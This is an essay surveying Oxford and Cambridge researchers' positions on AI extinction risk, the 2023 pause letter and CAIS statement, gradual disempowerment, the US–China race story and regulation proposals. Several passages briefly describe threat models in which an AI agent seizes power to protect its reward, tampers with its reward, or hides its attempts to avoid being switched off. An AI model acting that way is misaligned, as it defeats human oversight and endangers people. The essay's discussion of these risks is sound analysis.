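Critics outside Oxford objected to the pause letter within days. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepted that some long-term concerns are valid but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. He thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do and would lead companies to restrict access to their models even more. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent research group, agreed with many of the letter's concerns but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. DAIR also criticised the letter's longtermism and its neglect of exploitative practices at large companies.

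The CAIS statement drew similar complaints, which were sharper because company heads had signed it. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* listed harms that critics thought the statement overlooked, including exploited labour, stolen data and the use of natural resources. A law professor writing in Undark thought most signatories were sincere, but argued that a public fixation on extinction would benefit the industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with the tobacco firms of the 1950s, whose executives answered awkward evidence by sowing doubt. He argued that AI companies instead flood public debate with possible future dangers.

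This objection describes the motives of the heads of AI companies better than those of most of the Oxford signatories. Osborne and Véliz have both asked for tighter control of the largest firms, although Osborne co-founded an AI company, Mind Foundry. Véliz's complaint about powerful men is close to DAIR's. The objection still has some force as a claim about effects, because a professor's signature can make a company's message more credible whatever the professor intended.

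The usual reply to the criticism that warnings about future AI risks neglect present harms is that governments can deal with both. An opinion article in TIME compared this to climate change, where people routinely plan for effects twenty years away. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) goes further and treats the two problems as closely connected. A hiring program that learns to prefer men and a powerful agent that tampers with its reward have both learned something their developers did not intend. If Christian is right, work on one problem should help with the other, but a summit or regulator with little time may still have to choose between them.

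Narayanan's fear about restricted models also doesn't apply well to some signatories. Torr and Jakob Foerster, an Oxford engineer who signed both documents, co-wrote a 2024 paper in favour of responsibly open-sourcing generative AI models in the near and medium term.

Narayanan has since developed a broader case with Sayash Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from their much slower adoption by people and organisations, and argue that adoption is slow in safety-critical areas, which would give societies time to adapt. This directly challenges MacAskill, who expects AI research itself to speed up, but is less of an answer to Cohen, because the agent he describes would act whether or not anyone had adopted it.

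### The critics at Oxford

Two weeks before the CAIS statement, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in *No need to wait for the future* (2023) that AI was already spreading misinformation, reinforcing discrimination and consuming large amounts of energy and water. They said that people were not on a path to machines that surpass human intelligence, and that imagined catastrophes distract from these real harms. Their forecast about machine intelligence looks much weaker in late 2026, after three years of rapid progress, but their evidence of present harm does not depend on it.

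Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor of computer science, had made a similar distinction in *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020). He separated the disasters people imagine, such as runaway machine intelligence, from problems he thought more likely, such as lost jobs, biased algorithms and autonomous weapons.

In July 2023, BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, published an open letter denying that AI was "an existential threat to humanity". It said AI would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about its development and use. Taylor (2023) reports in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* that more than 1,370 people signed, including academics from Oxford, but does not name the academics. BCS had also called the proposed pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors. Many signatories of the CAIS statement could accept that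 AI will be a force for good if people make the right decisions. They disagree with the letter about what happens if people make the wrong ones, and its quoted passages offer no argument about that.

In the same set of October 2023 comments as Véliz, Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford professor of electrical engineering, argued that extrapolation is so unreliable that little can come of thinking about long-term risks without data. He wanted independent researchers to study failures of existing systems, such as driverless taxis in San Francisco, and apply the lessons to later risks. Osborne also thinks the evidence is limited, but she treats that as a reason for alarm. Both want better data from outside the companies, but they differ on what to do before it arrives. Tarassenko's approach works best if serious failures start small enough for people to learn from them. The agent Cohen describes might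 give no such warning, because a capable planner would avoid small, visible attempts that would lead people to switch it off.

Matthias Holweg, of Oxford's business school, said in 2023 that existential fears were "misplaced". He thought AI was several stages of development away from getting out of control, and that the urgent danger was unfair decisions about access to services such as finance and education. Two years later he joined some of the 2023 signatories in the red lines call for international limits on AI. Several supporters of the call feared extinction, but he may not have come to share that fear.

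Wachter and Mittelstadt returned to the subject in October 2026, when AI companies were themselves warning about existential risk. In *AI's existential crisis*, they argued that the public funds and fuels the technology and should demand more from the companies than promises of economic growth (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2026). Osborne and Véliz made a similar demand in 2023, when they called for democratic control of the companies.

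## What have the Cambridge signatories said about AI risk?

At Oxford, Michael Cohen described an AI agent that seizes power to protect its reward. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist when he signed both 2023 documents, also fears that AI systems could attack people. But he thinks people could lose control even without an attack, by gradually handing their work and decisions to machines.

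### Krueger and gradual disempowerment

Krueger says he initiated the CAIS statement. Mattila interviewed him in April and June 2026 for *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. Krueger said he had once assumed AI was centuries away, but changed his mind in 2012 when he heard about deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. He said he had hoped experts in the field would explain why he needn't worry, but found they had no good answers.

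Krueger now considers human extinction "more likely than not" on the current course and thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive within four years. Toby Ord put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10 over a century, so people who signed the same sentence can disagree widely about the odds.

Krueger thinks many AI safety researchers concentrate too much on technical failures, when the underlying causes are more likely to be social. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, develops this idea in detail. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present. People ensure this partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these systems also need human work and thought to function, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. This second kind of influence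 is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Companies make what people want because people spend the money they earn from work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. AI could take over nearly all mental work, leaving workers no other jobs to move to. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't.

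People might still grow richer for a time, through investments or government payments, but have less say in what the economy produced. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, so that some people could not afford necessities. Early prosperity would not reliably predict the outcome. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

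Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the damage it could do. AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves, which would weaken that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because other companies' models, trained on conversations that users posted, can now easily slip into the same character.

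Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators can't ignore everyone. Countries that depend on oil revenue tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and a state that depended on taxes from AI companies might be similar. Automated police and armies would not refuse orders, and could detect and stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to advise them and to draft and implement laws.

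Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another can backfire. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Meanwhile, companies would use their new wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

Aligning individual AI systems better would not be enough to prevent this, because each system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest measuring it first, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

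The philosopher Petr Jedlička disputes the assumption that society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Fear of AI could likewise lead to mass movements or major conflict before the machines were capable of replacing everyone. He complains that the feedback in scenarios of AI disaster only ever makes the danger worse.

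Mattila raised a related doubt with Krueger, saying that around a billion very poor people, and countries such as North Korea, already do without much modern technology. Krueger replied that anyone who refuses AI will become weaker and easier to exploit. He said that those who adopt it most eagerly will get richer, but their AI will decide how to spend the money.

Jedlička's criticism is strongest against the claim that the process would be hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect competition to wear it down, and they support this mostly by analogy, for instance with oil states, which still need human soldiers and officials. Their argument explains how people could lose bargaining power more convincingly than it predicts extinction, which requires several further steps.

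### Ó hÉigeartaigh and the race with China

One of the pressures Krueger describes is competition between countries, in which a cautious government may fall behind a less cautious one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has studied this competition for years and thinks American companies and officials have exaggerated it.

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that a real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and that even talk of a race was risky. They accepted that such talk partly reflected real changes, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. The pause letter's complaint about an "out-of-control race" was similar to their warning, which may be part of why ÓhÉigeartaigh signed it.

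He later examined the stronger claim that China is racing the United States to build superintelligence and gain lasting dominance. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this passage. The two positions are compatible, since a country can want to lead in AI without trying to build superintelligence first.

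In May 2026, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* set out much of the evidence, drawing on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. China's main AI strategy aims to spread useful applications through industry, and does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require. Chinese companies also have much less money than American ones. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion through investment rounds and a stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

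American companies have found the story useful. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests argued that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on President Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal.

The lack of a national computing project is better evidence than the strategy documents, because a government could leave its real aims out of a public plan. Neither rules out a change of course. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who said "The world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction," also worries that belief in a race could cause one.

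His conclusion matters for the pause letter because people often object that China would carry on while American laboratories stopped. If he is right, an international agreement is more realistic than these critics think. It would still have to deal with the race among American companies.

Other people in Cambridge and elsewhere are concerned about the race for different reasons. In June 2026, the Bennett School (2026), Cambridge's school of public policy, announced *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, an anthology of essays by politicians, diplomats and academics. The contributors warned that the arms-race story could become self-fulfilling and narrow political choices, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

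Ó hÉigeartaigh has discussed both extinction and more immediate risks from AI. In 2018, when he and other researchers published a report on malicious uses of AI, he warned of "day-to-day hazards" (Pham, 2018, *Control AI now or brace for nightmare future, experts warn*). In an interview with Vision that year, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he stressed that Nick Bostrom's warnings about existential risk did not refer to the AI systems of the time. He has since written a review of possible causes of human extinction. The podcast episode *Human extinction* covers this review and discusses misaligned AI alongside asteroids, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

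### Rees and Price

The astrophysicist Martin Rees fears misuse and breakdown more than a machine takeover. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he gave civilisation even odds of surviving to 2100, largely because new technology lets small groups do enormous damage by accident or on purpose. In *On the Future* (2018), he worried about societies that depend on elaborate networks, such as electricity grids, air traffic control and international finance, where one failure can set off others. AI adds to this danger when people rely on systems whose decisions they can't explain.

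Rees thinks machines may eventually surpass and outlast people, but he expects this to happen mostly in the distant future and away from Earth. The CAIS statement was still broad enough for him to sign.

The philosopher Huw Price's views were closer to the takeover argument. He became interested in the subject after sharing a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, who said he sometimes thought AI was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. In a 2012 article, Price and Tallinn argued that biology limits the human brain in ways that need not limit a computer, so there is no reason to expect machine intelligence to stop at the human level.

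Price did not assume such machines would be hostile. He compared people's position to that of gorillas, which are in danger mainly because humans have reshaped the world to suit themselves. He thought a serious possibility of such harm was enough to justify research, given how much was at stake and how few academics were studying the risk.

The gorilla comparison fits gradual disempowerment quite well, since gorillas lost their habitat without anyone planning to exterminate them. It is less helpful for explaining how machines would develop their own goals.

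### Avin, Burden and Maas

The best guide to the views of Shahar Avin and John Burden, who both gave radio interviews about the pause letter, is their research.

Avin helped create Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants act as governments and AI companies. In a 2024 paper, he and his co-authors drew lessons from 43 games. Races between players tended to make the simulated world less stable, and cooperation was important for avoiding catastrophe. Such games can show how sensible people make bad decisions under pressure, but the results also depend on the rules the designers chose.

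Burden studies how to test AI. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), he argued that the usual methods are inadequate and that this makes AI more dangerous, because developers can't tell what their systems can do. He suggested borrowing from the cognitive sciences, where researchers have long inferred abilities from behaviour. Maike Osborne, at Oxford, has made a similar complaint about single scores on fixed tests.

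Matthijs Maas works on law and international agreements. In a 2021 paper, he and Charlotte Stix argued that people worried about present harms and those worried about long-term risks could support many of the same policies without settling their deeper disagreement.

### The other signatories

Samuel Albanie, Krueger and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), as did Philip Torr and Jakob Foerster from Oxford. The paper describes 18 unsolved problems, including how little researchers understand about how these models reason.

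Anil Madhavapeddy, the professor of planetary computing, warned with colleagues in 2025 of a more immediate danger, that AI-generated papers could contaminate the scientific literature researchers rely on for evidence, including evidence about conservation.

Danit Gal has compared approaches to AI ethics in China, Japan and South Korea, including whether people treat AI as a tool or a partner. Christopher Markou co-edited *Is Law Computable?* (2020), a book on the limits of using computers for legal reasoning. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises a related concern, that AI could make the law incomprehensible to the people who live under it.

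Edoardo Gallo is an economist who studies networks, Henning Grosse Ruse-Khan specializes in intellectual property law, and Hirzi Luqman is a postdoctoral fellow. The signature lists don't include reasons for signing, so we can tell from them only that all three endorsed the wording.

### Critics at Cambridge

Neil Lawrence, Cambridge's DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, rejects the idea of AGI. In *The Atomic Human* (2024), he compared it to an artificial general vehicle, arguing that no form of intelligence is best for every situation, just as no vehicle is best for every journey. He thinks human intelligence is bound up with people's physical limits and vulnerability, which machines don't share. He worries more about companies using personal data to gain power over people.

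This criticism has some force against Price's early argument, which treats intelligence as something a machine could simply have more of. It matters less to Krueger's, because people could lose influence to many specialised systems if those systems were cheaper or more effective at most of the work that economies and governments depend on. Krueger also shares Lawrence's concern about manipulation by powerful companies.

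Stephen Cave, who leads CFI, has questioned where the fear of superior machines comes from. In a 2017 essay, he described how Western thinkers used claims about intelligence to justify ruling over women and colonised peoples. He argued that people who believe the cleverest should rule have a particular reason to fear a machine cleverer than they are. This history may explain why some people fear such machines, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. Price's gorillas, for example, are at risk because people have the power to harm them, whether or not people have the right to.

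Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued in 2019 that near-term and long-term concerns about AI are connected, and that researchers should stop treating them as competing. Kerry McInerney, another CFI researcher, has criticised the US–China race story on different grounds, arguing that it draws on old racist fears of China.

### Whether to halt, slow or regulate AI

Krueger wants governments to go much further than the six-month pause he supported in 2023. He helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute but left in early 2024, partly because he thought its safety testing gave false assurance. Through his new organisation, Evitable, he campaigns for enforceable international limits on AI. He told Mattila that the simplest solution would be to get rid of the giant AI data centres, the latest AI chips and the advanced techniques for making them, but let people keep their ordinary computers and phones.

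Mattila objected that such controls would give governments extraordinary power over information and private business, so their supporters must first show that extinction is plausible. Krueger answered that milder rules could require even more surveillance. For example, a law that kept a person in charge of important decisions would mean monitoring what people run on their own computers, because free versions of advanced models appear within about a year. Chip factories and large data centres are much easier to find. This is a good argument about enforcement, but it isn't evidence that extinction is plausible, and Krueger admits that nobody knows exactly how a catastrophe would happen.

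Avin has supported a less drastic approach, which would let developers continue their work if they met certain conditions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which he co-wrote, proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to register and report on them, and possibly licences. In his work on the AI race, Ó hÉigeartaigh places more emphasis on cooperation between governments, because national rules might not last without it.

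Albanie's position is further from Krueger's, judging by *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which he co-wrote at Google DeepMind. The paper describes safeguards that a company could develop alongside increasingly powerful AI. Krueger doubts this can work in time, because he thinks alignment and reliable testing could take decades to achieve, or prove impossible for the kinds of systems companies now build.

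They also disagree about which dangers such safeguards need to cover. Albanie and his co-authors focus on misuse and misalignment, and largely set aside harms that arise from many people and institutions acting together. Gradual disempowerment is one such harm, and it could happen even if a company made all its models safe by the paper's standards.
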